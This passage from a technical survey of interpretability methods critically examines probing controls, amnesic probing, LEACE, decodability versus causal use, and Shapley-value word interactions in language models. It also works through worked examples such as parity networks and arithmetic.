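Recent work adapts the controls to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning lead to success when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by learning only a state's position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. On Llama 3.1 8B, their AUROC, the probability of ranking a success above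 a failure, was higher by 0.284 on average. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the average difference was 0.263.

### Removing the property

None of these controls tests whether the model uses what the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, yet a probe could tell past from present in new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of model trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In a related comparison, starting with random vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82% to 61%.

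Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property and checking the model's behaviour. If w is a direction of length 1 that a probe reads, the formula

$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

removes it from the activation. They trained a probe on the activations from which BERT predicts words, removed its directions, trained another probe on the result, and continued until no probe could beat guessing the most common label.

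Removing the directions that encode coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. BERT encodes where phrases begin without using that information at the layer tested, although it may use it in earlier layers.

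The measured effect depends heavily on the method used to remove the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the others. LEACE removes all the information about the labels that a linear probe could use. The table gives the results for 45 fine-grained parts of speech.

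| Removal method | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.0% | 94.1% | – |
| Repeated probes | 765 | 10.8% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 16.7% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 16.3% | 71.0% | 94.0% |

BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so the repeated probes delete almost everything, and deleting the same number of random directions does even more damage. That result is therefore not evidence about part of speech. The other two methods give good evidence that the removed directions matter for predicting words. The size of the effect is less certain, since the drop is 29 points with one method and 23 with the other.

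Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then gave the model the correct tags and retrained its output layer, which raised word prediction to about 97% for both precise methods. They take this as a sign that the missing tags had caused the damage. But 97% is higher than the original 94%, so the extra training must have helped too.

Random directions are also a weak baseline, because activations may hardly vary along them. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares a probe's direction with 200 random ones along which the activations vary about as much. Removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy more than removing any of the 200, but it did not erase the property. A drop in performance after removing one direction therefore doesn't prove that the model needs the property.

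A good intervention completely changes the property it targets and leaves other properties alone. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used separate probes to measure how well interventions did both on a subject-verb agreement task in BERT. Methods that switched the subject from singular to plural, much like the interchange interventions of causal abstraction, were far more reliable than methods that tried to erase its grammatical number, though no method of either kind was reliable in every layer.

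### Decoding and intervention in newer models

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They instructed the model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They then split its activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few learned directions. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligns with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the difference between the "True" and "False" logits responds to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

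Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

Part of this gap exists only because the shared features had to influence the output to qualify. In another comparison, which avoids this problem, they chose 16 features by how much each contributes to the probe's score. That contribution depends on how active the feature is as well as on its direction. Removing these features changed 17.6% of answers, so a probe can help find features the model uses, but its weights alone don't identify them reliably.

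In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe. Probes separated legal boards from impossible ones perfectly at every layer, yet the models still proposed ordinary moves on the impossible boards. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models didn't use the distinction, because they had to give a move and had no way to reject a board.

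Their patching experiment is more informative. They took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and replaced the activation at the answer position with the one from the paired board. At layer 25 of 28, the model chose the paired board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching and 12 with an activation from an unrelated board. Patches at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, although probes on the middle layers could already decode whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. The middle layers may still matter, since later attention heads can copy information about the board from other token positions.

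A model may also use a property that a probe decodes poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) patched the activations of image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the parts of the image that contain objects affected the answer, even though a linear probe could barely decode the count from them. In the last layers, the probe decoded the count well, but patching had little effect.

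A model's use of a property can also change during training while the property stays decodable. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed two Pythia models through 19 training checkpoints. They measured how strongly the next-word loss responds to small changes along a probe's directions, compared with random directions and with a control task. For part of speech in the third layer of the larger model, this sensitivity peaked early and then declined, whereas probe performance usually keeps rising during training. Sensitivity is only a rough sign of use, but it shows that decodability doesn't capture everything that changes during training.

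### The same word in a probe and in a game

A small model shows how probes and Shapley values differ. Suppose it stores two numbers about a word. The first, s, is +1 for "love" and −1 for "hate". The second, p, is +1 if the word is a noun and −1 if it is a verb. Both words can be nouns or verbs, so s and p vary independently. The model outputs a sentiment score of 2s.

A linear probe reads the part of speech from p with 100% accuracy. We can define a game in which the players are the directions that hold s and p, the baseline is zero, and the payoff is the answer. If the word is "love" used as a noun, the payoff is 2 whenever s is present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value is 2 for s and 0 for p, because p never changes the payoff. These values show that the answer doesn't depend on the part of speech, even though the probe shows that the model stores it.

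The reverse inference, that the model ignores any direction with a Shapley value of zero, is less safe. As in earlier examples, the value can also be zero because contributions cancel or because the baseline matches the prompt. Showing that the model ignores a direction requires checking the direction's marginal contributions on many prompts.

In the opposite case, the whole word is the only player, and removing it sets both numbers to zero. A second model stores the same numbers but outputs 2p, so it detects nouns. Both models output 2 for "love" as a noun, and the word's Shapley value is 2 in both.

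| Measurement | Model that answers 2s | Model that answers 2p |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for sentiment | 100% | 100% |
| Probe accuracy for part of speech | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley value of the word | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of the direction for s | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the direction for p | 0 | 2 |

The probes and the word's score can't distinguish the two models, but the methods in the last two rows can, because they use probes to choose the players and the model's answer as the payoff. A well-chosen baseline also works. If "hate" as a noun replaces "love" as a noun, only the sentiment changes, and the word's Shapley value is 4 in the first model and 0 in the second. Both solutions require the researcher to think of the right property beforehand.

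They also require the right direction. Suppose that in the probe's training text "love" is always a noun and "hate" is always a verb. Then s and p are always equal, and the probe may give them the same weight. If it does, removing its direction from the activation (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), and the first model's answer falls from 2 to 0 even though that model never uses the part of speech.

### Probe accuracy as the payoff

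Some researchers combine the methods in the opposite way, treating neurons as the players and the probe's performance as the payoff. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, so guessing gives an accuracy of 1/2. In one network, two neurons each store the part of speech. In another, the word is a noun if the two neurons have the same sign and a verb if they differ, so neither neuron is informative alone. A linear probe trained on the second network gives every word a 1/2 probability of being a noun, while a probe with a hidden layer can learn the rule.

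| Neurons available to the probe | Two copies | Same sign, linear probe | Same sign, flexible probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of each neuron** | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Dividend of the pair** | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The game measures how the information is distributed among the neurons, and the dividend distinguishes duplicated information from information available only from both neurons together. The result depends on what the probe can learn and, like any probe result, doesn't show whether the model uses the information. If later layers read only the first of the two copies, both neurons still get 1/4, but the second would get 0 if the payoff were the model's answer.

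*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) applied this idea to image classifiers, scoring each neuron by its effect on a linear classifier's confidence that an image region shows a given concept. The method replaced absent neurons with random values and averaged the absolute value of each neuron's effect over many regions, so the scores don't satisfy efficiency. In one layer of the VGG-19 network, a single neuron contributed to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", although the network's training labels named only specific categories. Birds and cars shared some neurons, and the linear bird classifier responded to car wheels, a mistake that VGG-19 itself need not make.

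The players can also be words. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) uses nine token positions as players and rescales the probe's accuracy so that it is 0 when all nine are masked and 100 when none are. A position's Shapley value measures how much it helps the probe recover a grammatical property, which may differ from how much it helps BERT predict a word.

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) criticizes the practice of ranking neurons with a probe. Researchers often test a ranking with the same probe that produced it, so the result depends on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking. The neurons that encode a property also aren't necessarily the ones the model uses.

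Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, come closer to the model's own computation. They studied language models fine-tuned to score how well a document matches a query, and applied a copy of the final scoring step directly after a middle layer. The payoff is therefore an early version of the model's answer, before the later layers have acted. They grouped neurons by pairwise scores, one of which is

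$$-\bigl[v(\text{both removed})-v(i\text{ removed})-v(j\text{ removed})+v(\text{neither removed})\bigr],$$

averaged over inputs. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret a positive score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. But the formula gives −1 for an AND gate and +1 for an OR gate, so it has the opposite meaning. Still, removing their groups of neurons lowered performance on new kinds of data three to five times as much as removing groups found by ordinary clustering. The early score could not have shown that the later layers need these neurons, but the removal test does.

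## Whether word interactions are a model's inference patterns

Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the strongest claim for the game-theoretic approach, that a few interactions among the words of a prompt are the patterns a language model reasons with. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "It is raining cats and dogs!" The words "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" together push the model toward the meaning "heavy rain", and masking any one of them removes the effect.

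The argument that interactions are inference patterns rests on three premises: the interactions reproduce the model's output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of a prompt, a small number of them is enough, and many of them recur in other models. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical number at 50 to 150 per prompt. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) is more cautious, stating that the exact match with the model's output "partially guarantees that we can roughly consider" each interaction a pattern the model uses.

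### AND and OR interactions

An AND interaction is a dividend, so it contributes to the payoff only when all its words are present. Dividends describe redundancy clumsily. If any one of ten words is enough for an answer, all 1,023 nonempty groups of those words have a dividend of 1 or −1. The group therefore adds OR interactions, which contribute as soon as any of their words is present. It splits the payoff into two parts, v = v_and + v_or. The AND interactions, I_and, are the dividends of v_and, and the OR interactions are

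$$I_{\text{or}}(S)=-\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}v_{\text{or}}(N\setminus T).$$

This is the formula for xINT, the cross-interaction between ablated components, applied to words instead of components. AND interactions describe the effects of adding words to an empty prompt, and OR interactions describe the effects of removing words from the full prompt. Either kind can describe any game, as an example with two words, A and B, shows.

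| Game | Using only AND interactions | Using only OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | A: 1, B: 1, pair: −1 | pair: 1 |
| Both words are necessary | pair: 1 | A: 1, B: 1, pair: −1 |

For every coalition T, the interactions add up to the payoff:

$$v(T)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{\varnothing\ne S\subseteq T}I_{\text{and}}(S)+\sum_{S\cap T\ne\varnothing}I_{\text{or}}(S).$$

The group calls this universal matching. It is an identity, so it would hold even if the payoffs were random numbers. With ten words there are 1,024 payoffs and 2,048 interactions, so infinitely many sets of interactions fit perfectly. Chen and colleagues prove that the match holds however one splits the payoff. The match therefore can't be evidence that a model works this way.

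Matching the model's outputs using only the largest interactions is a different test, because random payoffs would fail it. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, that a few interactions are enough.

### How the count comes out small

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) first made the claim for a large language model, OPT-1.3B, in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*. They masked words with the model's padding token and used the 50 to 200 largest interactions to predict the model's outputs on all masked sentences. The predictions were close to the model's actual outputs and usually improved with more interactions. However, they measured the error as a standard deviation among neighbouring outputs, which leaves out any error those outputs share.

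*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) counted the interactions in three models that were at least 5% as large as the largest one. The models were run on sentences from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension passages. Each sentence had ten players and so 1,024 possible AND interactions.

| Model | Average number of interactions that counted | Share of 1,024 |
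|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 28.7 | 2.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | 50.5 | 4.9% |
| Aquila-7B | 30.1 | 2.9% |

These results describe how ten content words, picked by annotators, affect the model's output while the other words stay in place. The ten could not include stop words, a standard list of common words that includes "and" and "not", so no interaction could include the "and" in "cats and dogs" or the "not" in a negation. Ren and colleagues also dropped sentences where the model predicted a stop word or where the ten words made little difference to its confidence.

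The fitting procedure also adjusts the payoffs. It may change each one by up to 4% of the difference between the outputs for the full and the fully masked sentence, and it chooses the changes that make the interactions smallest. A five-word dividend combines 32 payoffs, so these changes can move it by up to 32 × 0.04 = 1.28 times the whole difference. The group argues that small noise in the payoffs would otherwise obscure the large interactions. Noise does accumulate in this way, but a language model gives the same probabilities each time it gets the same prompt. The "noise" therefore consists of small irregularities in the model's own function, and removing them makes the function look simpler than it is.

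The baseline matters even more. In the earlier parity game, where absent bits took random values, the only interaction was the triple's. If absent bits are set to 0 instead, every group of bits has an interaction at the input (1, 1, 1): 1 for each bit, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple. Changing the baseline therefore takes the same model's interactions from sparse to as dense as possible. In the 2024 study of legal judgments, the researchers trained the baseline vectors to give the sparsest interactions. This is a sensible way to get a short description, but the description is then short partly because the baseline was chosen to make it so.

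It is also hard to judge how much a short list leaves out by looking at the sizes of single interactions, because many small ones can add up to a large total. In one case from that study, the 50 largest interactions of SaulLM-7B, a model trained on English legal texts, had an average strength of 0.078, and the other 1,998 or so averaged 0.005. The strengths of the top 50 add up to about 3.9, and those of the rest to about 10. Many of the small interactions presumably cancel out in any given prompt, because otherwise the short list would predict badly.

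The best support for sparsity comes from the SPEX experiments described earlier, which were done outside the group. They used every word of a review as a player and tested the result on new masked prompts. They suggest that outputs on masked text often have a fairly short description, though a less complete one than the exact match implies.

### The sparsity theorem

Ren and colleagues also tried to prove that sparsity is to be expected. Let ū(m) be the average payoff of coalitions with m words, minus the payoff of the empty coalition. They make three assumptions:

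- No interaction involves more than M words, where M is smaller than n.
- ū(m) never falls as m grows, so the model is on average more confident when it has more of the text.
- Confidence does not collapse when words are missing: for some constant p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

The first assumption was very weak in the experiment, where M was 9 and n was 10, so it excluded only the interaction of all ten words. The second held for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences, depending on the model. The value of p averaged between 1.1 and 1.2.

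The proof starts from A(k), the sum of all interactions among k words, with their signs. A given group of k words lies inside a random coalition of m words with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Hence

$$\bar u(m)=\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}A^{(k)}.$$

The assumptions keep ū(m) between 0 and mᵖ ū(1), and this in turn limits the sums A(k). To get from a sum to a count, Ren and colleagues introduce η(k), the fraction of the interactions' total size that survives when positive and negative ones cancel. The number of k-word interactions of size τ or more is then at most

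$$\frac{|A^{(k)}|}{\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|}.$$

The difficulty is η, because the assumptions only constrain averages over coalitions, and large interactions can cancel in those averages. Suppose a prompt has eight words and each adds 1 on its own. For each group size from two to seven, give half of the groups an interaction of +1/2 and the other half −1/2. Then ū(m) = m, so all three assumptions hold with M = 7 and p = 1, but 254 of the 255 nonempty groups have a nonzero interaction. The theorem therefore needs a fourth condition that limits cancellation.

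Ren and colleagues call near-complete cancellation an extreme situation and accept that their bound becomes much higher when it occurs. But the group's later papers report a great deal of cancellation and present it as a finding.

The number of interactions found would have stayed below the bound whether or not the assumptions held, so comparing the two does not test those assumptions. The bound averaged 198 for OPT-1.3B, against 28.7 interactions found. By the definition of η, |A(k)| divided by |η(k)| is the total size of the k-word interactions. The bound is that total divided by the threshold, and no list of numbers can contain more entries above a threshold than this.

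Parity is the group's example of a task without sparse interactions. A small network that Ren and colleagues trained on the parity of ten bits had values of p between 9.9 and 19.7. They set parity aside as atypical because classifying by it involves no "inference patterns". But parity has a clear algorithm, so excluding it for this reason comes close to making their claim true by definition. They attribute sparsity to "the property of the task" and say that neither the network's architecture nor the sparsity of its weights is the essential reason. That seems right, and it makes sparsity weak evidence about what happens inside the network.

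### Which interactions recur

With both AND and OR interactions available, someone has to decide how much of each payoff goes to which kind. Chen and colleagues show the ambiguity with the function

$$f=x_1x_2x_3+x_2x_3+x_3x_4+(x_4\lor x_5),$$

where every input is 0 or 1. One can describe it with three AND interactions and one OR interaction, or replace x₄ ∨ x₅ with x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅ and use six AND interactions. The usual method gives each part half of the payoff plus or minus an adjustable number, γ(T), and searches for the values that minimize the total size of all interactions:

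$$v_{\text{and}}(T)=\tfrac12 v(T)+\gamma(T),\qquad v_{\text{or}}(T)=\tfrac12 v(T)-\gamma(T).$$

The search can give different answers depending on the starting values for γ. Chen and colleagues ran it twice on the same BERT model and the same sentence from a sentiment dataset, changing only those values. They took the 100 largest interactions of each kind from each run, and only 21% overlapped. If the interactions are BERT's inference patterns, at least one run's list must be mostly wrong.

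They respond by looking for the interactions that generalize best across models. They regard an interaction that appears in all models trained for a task as more faithful, and one that appears in only one model as possibly overfitted. This usefully makes the lists more stable, but some of the agreement comes from the search itself, because the method favors splits on which the models agree.

Even if nobody built in the agreement between models' interactions, it would have a simpler explanation than shared reasoning. Interactions are a rearrangement of a model's outputs on masked inputs, so two models that respond alike to masking will share their interactions, whatever they do internally. For example, any model that gives sensible scores to the masked versions of "Her acting never fails to impress" has a strong positive interaction between "never" and "fails". Interactions that recur across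 architectures are good evidence of a regularity in the task or the training text. It would be surprising if they were also evidence about the internals, given how differently the models may be built.

Interactions recur less across sentences. Shen and colleagues compared the interactions that OPT-1.3B used in different sentences and found an average similarity of 0.57 for the five largest interactions and 0.42 for the 30 largest.

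### Legal judgments

The 2024 study of legal judgments tried to grade the interactions. It tested two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen, and two legal models, SaulLM-7B (trained on English legal texts) and BAI-Law-13B (trained on Chinese legal texts). The cases came from five datasets, with 100 samples for each task. Two senior legal experts chose ten phrases per case, and a panel of 16 experts and volunteers voted on whether each phrase was relevant to the judgment, irrelevant or forbidden. A forbidden phrase might describe what someone other than the defendant did.

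An AND interaction counted as reliable if it contained at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. For an OR interaction, the reliable part was the share of its phrases that were relevant. By these criteria, more than half of the interaction effects were unreliable, even though the models' judgments appeared correct.

In the main example, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM correctly names Andy's crime as assault. The phrases "slightly injured" and "bit" contribute 0.47 and 0.33 to its score for that answer. But "with a shovel" and "death", which describe Bob's crime, contribute 0.93 and −1.04. Only 41.5% of the interaction effects were reliable. The study concludes that the model tends to memorize sensitive words, such as weapons, instead of working out who did what.

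The grading can't support this conclusion, because a perfect judge would fail it too. Suppose the judge's score for assault is 1, unless the text mentions a death and doesn't attribute it to Bob, in which case the score is 0 because Andy may be a murderer. With neither "death" nor "with a shovel" in the text, the score is 1. Adding only "death" makes it 0, and also adding "with a shovel", which identifies Bob as the killer, restores it to 1. The interaction for "death" is therefore −1 and the one for the pair is +1. The grading counts both as unreliable because they contain forbidden phrases, even though they cancel exactly and together reflect the judge's correct attribution of the death to Bob.

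The interaction of a single phrase measures its effect when the other nine phrases are missing. If the story no longer describes what Andy did, a shovel used as a weapon is a good reason to expect an assault. For the judgment of Andy, it matters whether Bob's actions still affect the answer when the whole text is present. Changing those actions in the full prompt would test this directly.

One of the study's other examples does include such a test. SaulLM answers "Robbery" when the victim of a knifepoint robbery is a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "Not mentioned" when he is a volunteer or a programmer. This is real evidence of a flaw, obtained by replacing one phrase in an ordinary sentence. The interactions may have helped to locate the problem, since one involving the occupation, "belongings" and "a day's work" fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when the victim was a volunteer instead of a judge.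 However, the test covers only a few hand-edited cases and doesn't measure how often such errors occur.

The study found that most of the strength lay in interactions among few phrases, and presents this as a challenge to the idea that models can reason in long chains. But the prompt it describes requires a one-word answer naming the charge, so the model had no chance to write out any reasoning. The study also reports that roughly 60% or more of the effects cancelled, but the figure was only 30% for SaulLM on one dataset. The other figures range from 63% to 98%. The study interprets the cancellation as ambiguity in the models' judgments, but careful attribution can also produce it, as in the example of the perfect judge.

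### Fine-tuning

In a May 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues used interactions to study why supervised fine-tuning sometimes helps large models and sometimes harms them. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on examples of prompts and good responses. The table lists the models and data.

| Data | Models |
|---|---|
| GoEmotions: about 58,000 Reddit comments with emotion labels | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B |
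| Unilaw-R1-Data: legal questions | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B |
| Dolly-15k: general instructions | Gemma 3 4B |

They trained for 30 passes through the data with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a fixed model. The payoff was the log odds of the first token of the correct response. At each checkpoint, they sorted the interactions into those that remained from the start, those that training had removed, and those that were new.

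Most removals happened within about the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions mostly involved many words, almost completely cancelled one another and hardly ever appeared in a second model. The surviving interactions involved fewer words, and in most cases more than half of their total strength recurred in the second model with the same sign. Later in training, many new interactions resembling the removed ones appeared, and the gap between training and test loss grew. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise for a short time and then overfits.

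The pattern recurred in every combination of model and data, and overfitting late in such a long run is entirely plausible. Each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps cover 64,000, slightly more than all of GoEmotions. The "extremely brief" useful stage therefore lasted about one full pass through that dataset, and the long overfitting stage consisted of repeating it. This is a good reason to stop repeating examples, but it doesn't support the paper's further suggestion that collecting large datasets for fine-tuning may add little. That would need a comparison with training on fresh examples.

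Zhang and colleagues go on to argue that the surviving interactions are the "backbone" of the model's predictions, and they offer three tests. The survivors cancel less, contribute more on average, and give a lower test loss when they alone predict the answer. All three tests depend on the same quantity, the signed sum of a group's effects. The third, for instance, converts the sum into a probability with

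$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum I}}.$$

Effects that cancel to 0 give the correct token a probability of 1/2, and effects that add up to 2 give it 0.88. A group with a larger positive sum always has the lower loss. The tests therefore support one another much less than three separate experiments would.

The recurrence results are more independent, but the second model was fine-tuned on the same data, which by itself encourages similar outputs. On the legal questions, the second model was only the other size of Qwen, and there was no second model for Gemma. Measurement error could also explain part of the contrast. Errors in the payoffs accumulate in interactions among many words, so such interactions would recur less often even if fine-tuning had no particular effect on them. The split between AND and OR adds instability, as the two runs on BERT showed. Extracting the interactions twice from the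 same checkpoint, with different starting values, would show how many seem to vanish or emerge when the model stays the same.

The test loss already provides a signal for when to stop training. Computing interactions took 30 to 50 seconds per prompt, and the reported sign of overfitting is that they change when the gap between training and test loss widens. They would be worth the extra computation if they revealed overfitting earlier, or if they showed which wording the model had overfitted to.

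### Arithmetic

Arithmetic is useful for comparing methods because people know several ways of doing it. In 17 + 25, for example, the four digits can be the players, with 0 as the baseline. The interactions then depend on which aspect of the answer is the payoff.

| Payoff | Interactions |
|---|---|
| The value of the answer | Each digit alone: 10, 7, 20 and 5 |
| The tens digit of the answer | "1" alone: 1; "2" alone: 2; "7" and "5" together: 1 |
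| 1 if the answer is 42, otherwise 0 | All four digits together: 1 |

In every row, four or fewer interactions reproduce the payoff exactly. In the second row, the interaction between "7" and "5" equals the carry. This shows that in addition the tens digit depends jointly on the two units digits. Anything that adds correctly has the same interactions, including a table with all the answers stored in advance, so the interaction doesn't show that the model carries a 1.

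Mueller and colleagues tested the carry with the interchange interventions described earlier, and found only partial agreement with the school method. No set of word interactions could have shown this, because the experiment creates internal states that no prompt in the game produces. But the experiment could only test an algorithm that somebody had already proposed. Word interactions can be computed without one, and would reveal, for example, that a model's answer depends on a word in the question that should be irrelevant.

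Shapley values of components, such as Dixit and colleagues' scores for the experts of Mixtral, locate parts that the model needs for arithmetic. Neither the interactions between digits nor the carry experiment on other models could locate these parts in Mixtral. The scores don't show whether any of those experts computes a carry.

In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Wen and colleagues connected word interactions more closely to a model's internals. They studied arithmetic in seven language models, using a payoff based on hidden states, the activation vectors inside a model. This payoff is the cosine similarity between the hidden state for a masked prompt and the one for the full prompt. Because every layer has hidden states, researchers can use this payoff to follow interactions through the network, whereas the final output gives only one set of interactions.

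However, the payoff no longer measures the answer. The full prompt always has a similarity of 1 to itself, whether the model gets the sum right or wrong. The hidden state may also hold information that later layers don't use, a problem that also limits probes.

Cosine similarity can itself create interactions. Suppose the fixed part of a prompt contributes (1, 0, 0) to the hidden state, one number contributes (0, 1, 0) and the other (0, 0, 1), and the model just adds them. The similarity to the full state is 0.577 with neither number, 0.816 with one and 1 with both. The interaction between the numbers is therefore 1 − 0.816 − 0.816 + 0.577 ≈ −0.06, even though the numbers do not interact in the hidden state. The effect is small in this example, but it means a weak interaction at some layer may not reflect a step in the calculation.

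A more specific payoff would avoid some of these problems. One could train a probe to predict the carry from the hidden state and use its score as the payoff at each layer. The model may combine "7" and "5" at the layer where they begin to interact strongly. Swapping the activations at that layer, as Mueller and colleagues did, would test whether the answer depends on that combination.

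## Whether attributions reveal mechanisms

Any model that adds 17 and 25 correctly has the same interactions among the digits, whether it carries a 1 or looks up the answer. This is one case of a general argument:

1. An attribution depends only on the payoffs v(S).
2. When the players are inputs, networks with different mechanisms can have the same payoffs.
3. An attribution to inputs therefore cannot show which of these mechanisms a network uses.

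The first premise is true by definition for Shapley values, dividends and interaction indices. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a division rule as a summary of 2ⁿ payoffs in n numbers, and a summary can't contain information that the payoffs lack.

Some researchers want attributions to ignore the mechanism. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires two networks to have the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. Training can reach different weights that compute the same function, and they argue that attributions shouldn't depend on which weights it reached. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) extends the axiom to interaction scores. It faults a method that infers interactions from a network's first layer, because networks that compute the same function can have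 very different first layers. Researchers who study mechanisms want to understand these differences.

### Three networks for parity

A network can compute the function from the earlier parity game in several ways. Two of them use XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two input bits is 1.

- The left-first network computes x₁ XOR x₂, then combines the result with x₃.
- The right-first network computes x₂ XOR x₃, then combines the result with x₁.
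- The counting network adds up the three bits and checks whether the total is odd.

All three networks give the same output for each of the eight possible inputs. If absent bits are replaced with 0, 1 or random bits, every payoff is the output on one of those inputs or an average of the outputs on several. The three networks therefore have the same value function and the same attributions. With random bits, for example, each bit of the input (1, 0, 0) has a Shapley value of 1/6 in every network.

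An interchange intervention can distinguish the networks. Each network runs on (0, 0, 0), where the output is normally 0, but its intermediate value is replaced with the value from a run on another input.

| Source of the intermediate value | Left-first | Right-first | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the left-first network, the intermediate value for (1, 0, 0) is 1 XOR 0 = 1, and combining it with x₃ = 0 gives 1. The intermediate value for (0, 0, 1) is 0, so the output stays 0. Each network gives a different pair of results for the two swaps.

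These swaps would not distinguish the counting network from one that computes the parity in a single step, because the intermediate value determines the whole output in both networks. Recording the intermediate value would distinguish them, since the count is 2 for (1, 1, 0) and 0 for (0, 0, 0), while the parity is 0 for both inputs.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu et al., 2026) measures how much evidence such a recording provides. It compares two noisy parity networks, one with feedback connections and one without, that have the same output probabilities two steps after any given input. Setting the input and reading the output at that moment therefore cannot distinguish the networks, however many trials are run. Recording a single unit inside the network gives expected odds of 20 to 1 for the correct answer after about 17 trials.

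The question of which operation comes first also arises in language models. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z without errors. If the payoff is the sum, each number's Shapley value is the number minus its baseline, whichever two the model adds first. They used swaps to test each order at every layer. Up to layer 4, the model held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 only the complete sum remained. In between, adding X and Y first fitted better than the other orders, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can't use Z when it processes Y. But no order fitted completely, and they concluded that the model holds different partial sums for different inputs.

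### The same answers but different payoffs

The argument requires networks to agree on masked inputs as well as ordinary ones. Suppose the baseline for each bit is 1/2, and the left-first and right-first networks compute a XOR b as a + b − 2ab. The counting network outputs 0, 1, 0 and 1 for totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and interpolates linearly between these values. All three networks agree on the eight ordinary inputs, but at (1/2, 1/2, 0), where the first two bits are masked, the left-first and right-first networks output 1/2 and the counting network outputs 1.

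| Shapley values at (1, 0, 0), baseline 1/2 | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-first and right-first | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Counting | −1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The attributions now distinguish the counting network from the others, although they don't show that it counts. The left-first and right-first networks still have the same attributions, and they would with any baseline, because their formulas are equal for all numbers.

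Two language models can give the same outputs on ordinary prompts but different outputs on masked ones. Their attributions may then differ only because the models handle masked text differently, a problem that Sundararajan and colleagues already suspected for Shapley values.

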